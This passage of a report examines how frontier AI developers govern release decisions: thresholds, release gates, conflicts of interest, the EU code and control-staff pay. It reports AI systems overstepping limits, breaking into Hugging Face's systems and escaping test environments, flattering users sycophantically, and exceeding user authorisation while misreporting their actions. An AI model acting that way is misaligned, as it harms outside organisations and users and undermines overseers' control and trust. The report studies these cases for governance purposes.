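OpenAI published a second set of rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. The document doesn't name the person who decides, and refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details.

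The newer document is clearer about who can change the rules. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of preparedness and safety systems, the general counsel and several other executives can propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents any material change to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes it with reasons within 30 days. The procedure doesn't require approval from either body. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it may therefore have less say over the threshold that would justify doing so.

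Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of its older Preparedness Framework. In the older one, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers and to stopping development of a model that reaches a critical level of certain capabilities. Under the newer one, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and there is no equivalent rule on stopping development. OpenAI had already stated that the two frameworks work together and that the older one can go beyond the law. But California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it.

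By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months, although it had promised a review at least once a year. The framework predates the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it to classify the model Astra on 1 September. OpenAI had announced a rewrite in August, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring introduced at the same time has a computing overhead of about 20%. Because of that overhead, somebody will eventually ask to switch off part of the monitoring, and the new rules need to specify who can approve the request.

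OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. If review is optional, its value depends largely on who chooses which cases the group sees, and a product team would have little reason to volunteer a difficult one.

It is also unclear who now collects the group's evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

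### Anthropic's scaling officer and its trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making sure that the company designs and follows the policy properly. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's summary of its 2026 changes does not mention giving that decision to anyone else.

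Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. He can understand technical arguments that most compliance officers could not follow, and he is senior enough to act on them. But he oversees the rules for models that his research helps to produce, which is self-review, and as a founder he has a large shareholding. In Schuett's version of the three lines model, a chief scientist would be in the first line and risk monitoring would be in the second.

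The main counterweight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust request an outside review of its Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from its models. The Trust also gained a right to regular briefings and the power to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. These changes give it better information and some protection against Anthropic choosing a sympathetic reviewer. The Trust could use what it learns when it next elects directors, but the changes do not give it a general veto over releases.

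Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

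The pledge had limited what Anthropic's executives could decide, and dropping it returned the decision to them. The people who now weigh a pause against the loss of a market include founders with large shareholdings. They might still decide well, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure never gave much protection. In exchange, Anthropic offered more disclosure through the Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Like published federal waivers, these let outsiders criticise a decision but not stop it.

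A developer can also relax a rule by changing its threshold. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. One revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely, and another reworded the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

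A new threshold may be stricter or just clearer, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions so that anyone can compare the old and new wording. But a revision can also have the same effect as a waiver without anyone having to call it one, as happened when JPMorgan's new risk model brought a trading unit back under its limit.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy is a small example of a developer judging its own compliance and then changing its own rules. The company had promised to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late. It concluded that the delay posed minimal risk and had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Both conclusions about the delay may be correct.

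The evaluators' independence matters more as the tests become less decisive. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling out that capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Google's responsibility team moves to global affairs

Google separates decisions about models from decisions about the products built on them. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other reviews cover applications, according to Google's annual update on responsible AI (Google, 2026). An AGI Futures Council, whose members include senior managers and directors of Google's parent company Alphabet, complements these forums. In early 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer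 and the vice president for responsibility.

Google DeepMind sets out its rules in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The April 2026 version added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, supports several of the new safeguards but calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement. Outsiders supply some of the evidence, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

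DeepMind both builds and approves the Gemini models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), Demis Hassabis moved from running DeepMind to chairing it in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took charge of its operations, including the development of Gemini. The executive responsible for producing Gemini on time therefore also runs the organisation that decides whether it is ready.

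In early September, Google moved a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). In 2024, Google had moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as quoted in Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*.

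Suppose the team finds, a week before a launch, that a new model can help criminals break into company networks. A manager inside DeepMind might want to call the problem minor, because fixing it would delay the launch. A manager in global affairs has less reason to care about the date but might object to how the finding is worded, because a legislator could quote it at a hearing.

In accountants' terms, the move therefore seems to have weakened a self-interest threat and created an advocacy threat. The new conflict is more likely to affect what Google writes down and publishes than whether it releases on time. The team is also less close to the engineers than it was. That closeness made its members more likely to be lenient, but it also helped them hear about problems early.

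How serious this is depends on details an organisation chart does not show. The team would remain fairly independent if it kept full access to unreleased models, sent its findings directly to the Launch Review forum, and did not need policy staff to approve its wording. If it lost all three, the old arrangement would have been better. A central risk department that did no lobbying and could report to Alphabet's board would avoid both conflicts. As DIGITIMES describes it, the reorganisation moved people who assess risks but does not appear to have moved the more important power to accept them.

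### Meta's questionnaires for product teams

Meta has used different procedures for its frontier models and for ordinary changes to its products. Under the *Frontier AI Framework* it published in February 2025, senior managers review a risk rating informed by researchers inside and outside the company. A "high" rating means Meta will not release the model until it has reduced the risk, and a "critical" rating means it will stop development. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so if he disagrees with those managers, nobody inside Meta can overrule him and other shareholders cannot outvote him.

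Meta's procedure for reviewing products changed more. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which staff had checked new features for harm to users' privacy and safety. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated questions. Internal documents seen by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews on sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk department because automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

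Automation can help by applying rules consistently and freeing reviewers to study the difficult cases. But the conflict of interest can then affect how people answer the questionnaire. If the insurer's product lead has to say whether her system could harm vulnerable customers, and "no" leads to immediate approval, she has a strong incentive to find reasons to answer "no". Since a reviewer can no longer ask her a follow-up question, the best protection is for someone outside the team to check a random sample of answers.

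These reports describe 2025, and Meta may have changed its procedures since. According to Not For Private Gain, Meta's models are among those that have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after someone accidentally left them running without proper containment. The incident gives reason to question Meta's controls, but it involved testing and doesn't show that automated product reviews caused it.

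### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their rules if competitors do not follow similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements when a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its use of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

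Anthropic's version relies on marginal risk, the additional danger from one more model when others like it already exist. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on this argument. Meta's 2025 framework builds the comparison into its threshold. A model is "critical" only if it would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so one with the same abilities as a rival's might never qualify.

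The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer gains little by stopping alone. If a criminal can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, refusing to release a similar one protects few people, and the careful developer loses customers and influence over the industry.

The argument depends on whether the dangers from different developers' models add up. Suppose each of five developers has a model with a 0.4% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the danger is misuse, and a criminal needs only one model, the first release may create nearly all of the 0.4% and the fifth almost none. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, each release adds a separate risk and the total is close to 2%, even though each developer could truthfully say that it had added only a small part. A clause based on marginal risk is therefore much easier to defend for misuse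 than for loss of control.

Even for misuse, some developer has to release first, and every developer can claim to expect that another will. A developer that invokes the clause must also judge a rival's safeguards, which it knows less about than its own. Its staff have an incentive to rate those safeguards as poor, because doing so makes their own work look better and permits an earlier release. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits the damage but still allows weak safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could meet this particular requirement by blocking only 61%.

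Anthropic has the better procedure because it requires approval from a body whose chair receives a fixed fee rather than shares. OpenAI has stricter conditions but doesn't require equivalent approval from people outside the decision. A developer could combine Anthropic's procedure with OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI's newer framework is stricter than the older document in that it has no competitor clause. But it doesn't define precisely what level of remaining risk is acceptable, so comparisons with rivals could still influence the decision.

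### What the EU code expects

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four roles and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume sufficient.

| Role | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
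| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, reporting to the board or another independent body |

This is close to the three lines model, with a board committee above it. The code lets people who gain from deployment manage its risks, so a head of product may be responsible for the risks from her own product. But it requires a different executive to monitor her and somebody else to check them both. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

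OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so this board is poorly placed to overrule the parent company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a more convincing overseer, but a few part-time directors without their own staff would struggle to meet the code's standard on resources. OpenAI's framework mentions legal and compliance reviews but doesn't name an internal auditor for its risk decisions. The public version is a summary, and OpenAI may give regulators more detail.

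If Kaplan's job as Anthropic's chief science officer includes running research, he would not fit the code's description of the monitoring executive. Anthropic could satisfy the code by assigning the monitoring to another senior executive while Kaplan kept ownership of the risk.

The code's separation rule would not have stopped Google's reorganisation. Global affairs doesn't build models, so a team there is further from research and product development than it was in DeepMind. Developers' promise in the code to promote a healthy risk culture is more relevant. Signs of such a culture include that the staff who assess risks have suitable incentives and enough independence to give an unbiased view, and that staff feel able to challenge decisions and know how to report concerns. A lobbying department could fall short of these standards even if it complies with the separation rule.

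These commitments are easier to write down than to verify. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, has published a template based mainly on this chapter, with sample wording and blanks for a developer to fill in. The template saves work and makes frameworks easier to compare, but a regulator who receives a completed copy still has to find out whether the monitoring executive has ever changed a decision.

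Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. The Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe, so Meta has to show by other means that it manages their risks adequately.

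## Deciding on a release under deadline pressure

A company can give its release decisions to the right people and still decide badly in the last week before a launch. By then its sales staff have usually promised customers a date, while the testers may still be waiting for the final version of the system. A company can better resist this pressure with a release gate, a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated criteria or someone formally waives them. The insurer could place one between trialling its claims agent and using it on every claim.

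A fixed release date can make a company accept more risk even if nobody misjudges it. The insurer would release its claims agent early if the probability of failure were below 3% (a $300,000 gain divided by a $10 million loss). Suppose the sales department then announces the date, and cancelling the launch would cost another $200,000 in refunds and wasted advertising. The threshold rises to 5% ($500,000 / $10 million), although the agent is no safer. The sales department has raised the company's tolerance for risk without consulting the person responsible for accepting it. The easiest protection is to announce a date only after the system has passed the gate.

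### The steps of a release gate

The company first writes its criteria, before anyone sees a result. Kunda's experiments showed that people judge evidence they dislike more harshly, so criteria written afterwards are likely to fit whatever the tests found. The insurer might allow no more than one wrongful refusal in 400 claims, measured on 3,000 claims that the engineers have never seen. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic gave related advice in a November 2026 paper, recommending that an evaluation start from a clearly defined question about the behaviour it tests. The criteria should also cover what happens if two tests give conflicting results.

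The next step is to set a minimum testing time based on the rarest fault the company wants to catch. If a serious fault affects one claim in 500 and testers can read 100 claims a day, they have a 5% chance of missing it in 15 days of testing and a 37% chance in five days. The testing time should be counted from when testers receive the version the company intends to release. If the engineers deliver it four days late, the launch moves back four days.

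The risk assessor and the person who accepts the risk sign separate documents. The assessor records the probability and severity of harm before the two of them discuss the launch. An executive who wants to go ahead despite a 4% chance of failure has to write that he accepts that risk and explain why. If he asks the assessor to reconsider, hoping for 2%, her original estimate is already on record.

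Anyone who tested the system may add an objection in their own words, and the executive must answer it in writing before the launch. Three sentences are enough for most objections. The answer is often more useful to a later reader than the objection, because it shows whether the executive understood the problem.

A waiver needs a named owner, a reason, an expiry date and a default action that takes effect when it expires. For instance, if the insurer's testers have not finished testing the agent on claims in other languages by 30 April, the agent stops handling those claims unless the owner obtains a new waiver. Without a default, a waiver can easily become permanent, as many of NASA's did.

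Finally, the company names one person who can stop the release, and a deputy for when that person is away. Both must be able to act without the consent of whoever set the release date, and they should keep this power after the launch.

| Step | How pressure defeats it | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written in advance | Someone loosens a threshold or redefines a failure after seeing the results | Edits dated after the first test |
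| Minimum testing time | The final version arrives late but the launch date stays the same | Testers' records that start late, or refer to a different version from the one released |
| Separate assessment and acceptance | A manager asks the assessor to reconsider | Several drafts in which the estimate falls without new evidence |
| Recorded dissent | Staff raise objections only in conversation, or have no time to write them down | Many launches with no objection on file |
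| Waivers with an owner and an expiry date | The owner renews them without reading them, or calls an exception a clarification | Renewals with identical wording, or a missed criterion with no waiver |
| Power to stop | The person who holds it hears about the problem too late | A first briefing dated after the public announcement |

Each trace can have an innocent explanation. An edit after the first test may correct a real mistake, and a launch may draw no objections because the system is very good. A trace is more informative when it appears in launch after launch.

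A company can also bypass a gate. Before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they had discovered a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. In a case like this, the gate's files may contain nothing unusual, and the evidence is a release that has no matching entry in them.

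A release gate can fail under pressure from people with a stake in deployment, but it can also fail because no reasonable test would have caught the fault, or because the staff were using the procedure for the first time. If incentives are to blame, tests should get shorter when a rival or an investor is watching. If the fault was a technical surprise, people with nothing to gain would have missed it too. If the cause was inexperience, failures should become rarer with practice.

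### A launch the day before a rival's conference

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. It chose the date to draw attention away from Google, according to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). One of the article's sources said safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

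The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations required by OpenAI's new preparedness framework into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. One person told the newspaper that the company "basically failed at the process".

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously, disagreed. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

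Fallback plans help a company resist deadline pressure because it loses less money by refusing a release. Suppose the insurer could launch its older recommendation system on the announced date, and the claims agent would bring in only $100,000 more than that system. The company's threshold for releasing the agent would fall from 5% to 1%. But a fallback helps only if the safety test results arrive in time to use it. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not finished or verified all the safety tests by launch day, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

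At the time, OpenAI's published rules barred it from releasing a model with more than "medium" risk until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the limit for persuasion, its ability to change people's views. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the medium rating was correct. To settle this, outsiders would need the test records and the criteria that applied at launch. They can't rely on the current framework because OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk in its April 2025 revision, a change that critics quoted by Fortune (2025) called a mistake.

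Incentives explain the short testing time better than surprise does, because staff saw the problem coming and asked for more days. Inexperience explains some of the disorder, since GPT-4o was the first big test of the framework. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

Later reports make inexperience a less convincing explanation. A source told Kahn and colleagues that in September 2024 Altman pushed for a quick release of the model o1 to impress potential investors, and that the company overruled teams who thought it wasn't ready. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers had only days with the model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4.

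OpenAI disputes this account and says that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Two members of its board's safety committee said that the o1 release involved rigorous evaluations. The company also attributes part of the shorter testing time to automation, which could be true, because a machine can run in an hour a set of questions that once took people a week. Most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from anonymous staff, and those who were satisfied with the testing had less reason to talk to journalists. No public evidence shows what longer testing would have found.

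### Testers' doubts against users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before the launch and how the company weighed them.

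The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version with those from other users. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

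The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the A/B test lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

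The launch criteria also did not cover the testers' doubts. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The testers therefore had only an impression to weigh against good test results.

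Commenting on OpenAI's account, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. But the AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that testers often find models odd and that it can be very hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little.

A gate can let such doubts delay a launch briefly. The insurer could decide in advance that if two of its six testers record the same concern, the launch waits three days while someone designs a test for it. At $3,300 a day, the delay would cost about $10,000. OpenAI's own remedy goes further by committing it to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

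Technical surprise explains the fault itself fairly well. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thinks the changes may have caused the problem together. General inexperience is a weaker explanation, because the company had already released several major updates to the model. However, it said it had not fully appreciated how many people now asked ChatGPT for personal advice.

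OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and surprise does not explain why. The company earns money when people like ChatGPT and keep using it, so it has a commercial reason to trust a measure of approval. That this reason influenced the decision is an inference, since OpenAI's account mentions neither revenue nor a deadline. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign of a premature release, but a company can forget a test without being in a hurry. OpenAI wrote the account itself and did not name the person who made the decision or say how many testers had doubts. Both details would help show whether a stake in the launch affected the outcome.

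### Warnings about monitoring

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, warning that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet the release dates, and OpenAI added no security measures, according to the version of the report in DT Next. Two employees also said that staff had raised such concerns for months and the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

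OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. His comments in the article do not address the executives' reported answer about release dates. The New York Times discloses in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but says its reporters saw the messages.

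The warnings may look more striking now than they did at the time. If staff at a large developer send 100 warnings a year and executives reject 90, one rejected warning may precede a disaster while the other 89 come to nothing, and newspapers would report only that one. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement unless the reason for it was bad.

The executives' reported reason was bad because it concerned only the schedule. If they had replied that the existing monitoring would catch any escape within minutes, they would have given an estimate of the risk that someone could check. Their reported answer amounts to accepting a risk without first assessing it, which the separate signatures in a release gate are supposed to prevent.

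This makes incentives a better explanation here than in the sycophancy case, but the other explanations may still be partly right. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, so part of the problem may be that the whole industry underestimated what its models could do. But these companies also compete with each other, and that may have made them all hurry. Joshua Saxe, a security executive quoted in the report, blamed both OpenAI's rapid growth and its focus on beating competitors. The full emails are not public, and it is unclear whether the monitoring that the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

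The harm also happened during testing, before OpenAI released the models involved, so a gate at the public launch would have come too late. Developers need an earlier gate, before they first give a capable model tools and a difficult task. It should include criteria for who is watching the model and how they can intervene. A deployer also needs an earlier gate if its tests can affect the outside world. The insurer should pass one before it connects the claims agent to its real payment system, even briefly.

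Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the "critical" level of its framework, where the company had pledged to pause development. In early September, more than a month later, OpenAI first announced that a model had reached that level. The experts may have read the threshold too broadly, and an investigation takes time. But if a developer promises to pause once a model crosses a threshold, whoever decides whether the model has crossed it also decides whether to pause. The gate should specify who makes that decision and by when.

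### A critic from inside

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned and published his criticisms in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. He left soon after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but TechCrunch reported no connection between the events.

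Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he called this trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not cause a disaster.

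OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

How strict a release gate should be depends partly on whether the company can reverse the harm. Trial and error can be reasonable for faults that users notice quickly and the company can reverse, because the company may learn more from a small release than from another month of tests. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophantic update, but the company noticed the problem within two days of release and needed about another day to restore the old version. Trial and error is not defensible for an attack on another company's computers, which OpenAI could not undo by restoring an old model. Similarly, the insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a week late with an apology, but it can do much less for a family that has already sold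 its home.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than its rules. He described his former colleagues as people who "try to make good choices", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. Incentives could still have influenced their decisions, because well-meaning people can give too much weight to a deadline that their bonus or reputation depends on. Inexperience could also have played a part, since he argued that AI companies do not yet know how to run such dangerous operations and that people in other industries do.

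The remedy depends on which diagnosis is right. A company that only lacks experience can hire engineers from airlines and nuclear plants. If the company's incentives are also at fault, those engineers will need the power to delay a launch, or their emails will soon go unanswered too. Robinson saw more launches than almost any outsider could, but he argued from his own experience and did not compare OpenAI with a slower developer.

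### Models and training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but in internal tests it was more likely to exceed what users had authorised and less reliable in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

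OpenAI held the model back because of test results, even though it had a release date, a nearly finished product and a developer conference the next day. That decision is better evidence of a working release gate than any written policy. The faults were also similar to the ones OpenAI had missed or overridden in April 2025, when it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, so the company may have learned from that mistake.

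Incentives could also explain the decision, because they had changed since the spring. After the Hugging Face attack, another failure would have harmed OpenAI much more through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Refusing also did the company fairly little harm. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers still had a new model to use, much as the fallback plan for GPT-4o would have given them an older version. The case shows that OpenAI can refuse a release under these conditions. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival had just taken the lead and it had nothing else to sell.

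The public record also lacks the details needed to judge the release gate. OpenAI has not published the criteria the model failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wrote them before the tests. It is unclear who made the decision and whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. Ray (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

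OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. If it releases a later version, it could publish that version's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. A higher score would suggest that OpenAI had fixed the fault. If OpenAI used a new set of tests instead, readers couldn't rule out that it had lowered its standard.

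Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make such decisions about a potentially dangerous product. The argument holds even if OpenAI judged this model perfectly, because the public still depends on it to judge the next one equally well. An outside authority would need detailed test results to do better, and most of those currently come from the developers.

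OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after one of them reached the internet from a training run that was supposed to be offline.

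These pauses followed incidents, so they are weaker evidence for release gates than the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. They show that both companies could stop commercially important work, often because of technical surprises, but not that either would have stopped because of a warning alone. It is also unknown how much the pauses set the companies back. A two-week pause may delay the next model by two weeks, or not at all if engineers had other work to finish first.

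In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Some of that time may have gone into checking whether the alert was real. At the insurer, a claims agent working around the clock would handle about 11 claims in two and a half hours, and staff could reread them all the next morning. An agent that can write and run its own code could do far more in the same time. Companies can include a maximum time from alert to shutdown in their criteria and practise meeting it, including at night when the person who can stop the system is asleep.

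## Paying and protecting the people who can object

A person who can stop a release must also be willing to do so. If the insurer's risk reviewer loses a bonus whenever she delays the claims agent, or expects to be fired for objecting, she will rarely stop a release.

### Bank rules for the pay of control staff

Banking has the most developed rules on how to pay risk staff, because regulators partly blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bonuses that rewarded short-term profit. In its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, asked banks to pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, control staff should earn any bonus by meeting the objectives of their own function, and a board committee directly oversees the pay of senior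 risk and compliance officers.

Under such rules, the insurer could still pay its reviewer a bonus, but only for things like finishing reviews on time or finding faults that a second tester confirms. Her pay should not be low, either. Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength of a bank's risk management partly by whether its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives. A company that pays its reviewers much less than its engineers will lose its best reviewers to the product teams.

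Someone outside the product line should appraise the risk reviewer. But an outsider who can't judge her work may count what is easy to see, such as the launches she delayed, or ask the head of AI for his opinion, which restores his influence over her appraisal. A better method is to have a second reviewer read a few of her assessments each year and report on their quality.

Shares are harder to deal with at an AI developer, where they can be worth far more than a salary. A developer could pay reviewers the same total in cash or in a diversified fund, or have them sell shares on a schedule fixed long before any release decision. It could also let trustees who own no shares make the final decision. Such trustees have less reason to favour a release, but they don't share the company's losses after a failure, and they may depend on executives for information and reappointment.

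### When refusal becomes the safe choice

Without a release bonus, the reviewer is biased towards delay. The insurer can reduce this bias by rewarding accurate estimates. Before a second tester examines a random batch of the agent's decisions, the reviewer could state the probability that he will find a serious fault. A standard scoring rule then sets her penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

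The outcome is 1 if the tester finds a fault and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose she believes the probability is 10%. If she says 10%, her average penalty is 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²). If she says 50% to protect herself, it is 0.25, and if she says 0% to please the head of AI, it is 0.10. Honesty gives the lowest average penalty, but saying 0% raises it by only 0.01, so the rule corrects excessive caution better than it corrects mild optimism. The rule also requires frequent outcomes, so it can't score her estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

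### Deferral and clawback

The people who accept risk may still receive bonuses, but banks use three methods to tie those bonuses to later results. Deferral delays part of a bonus for years. Malus cancels a deferred part before the bank pays it, and clawback makes someone return money already received.

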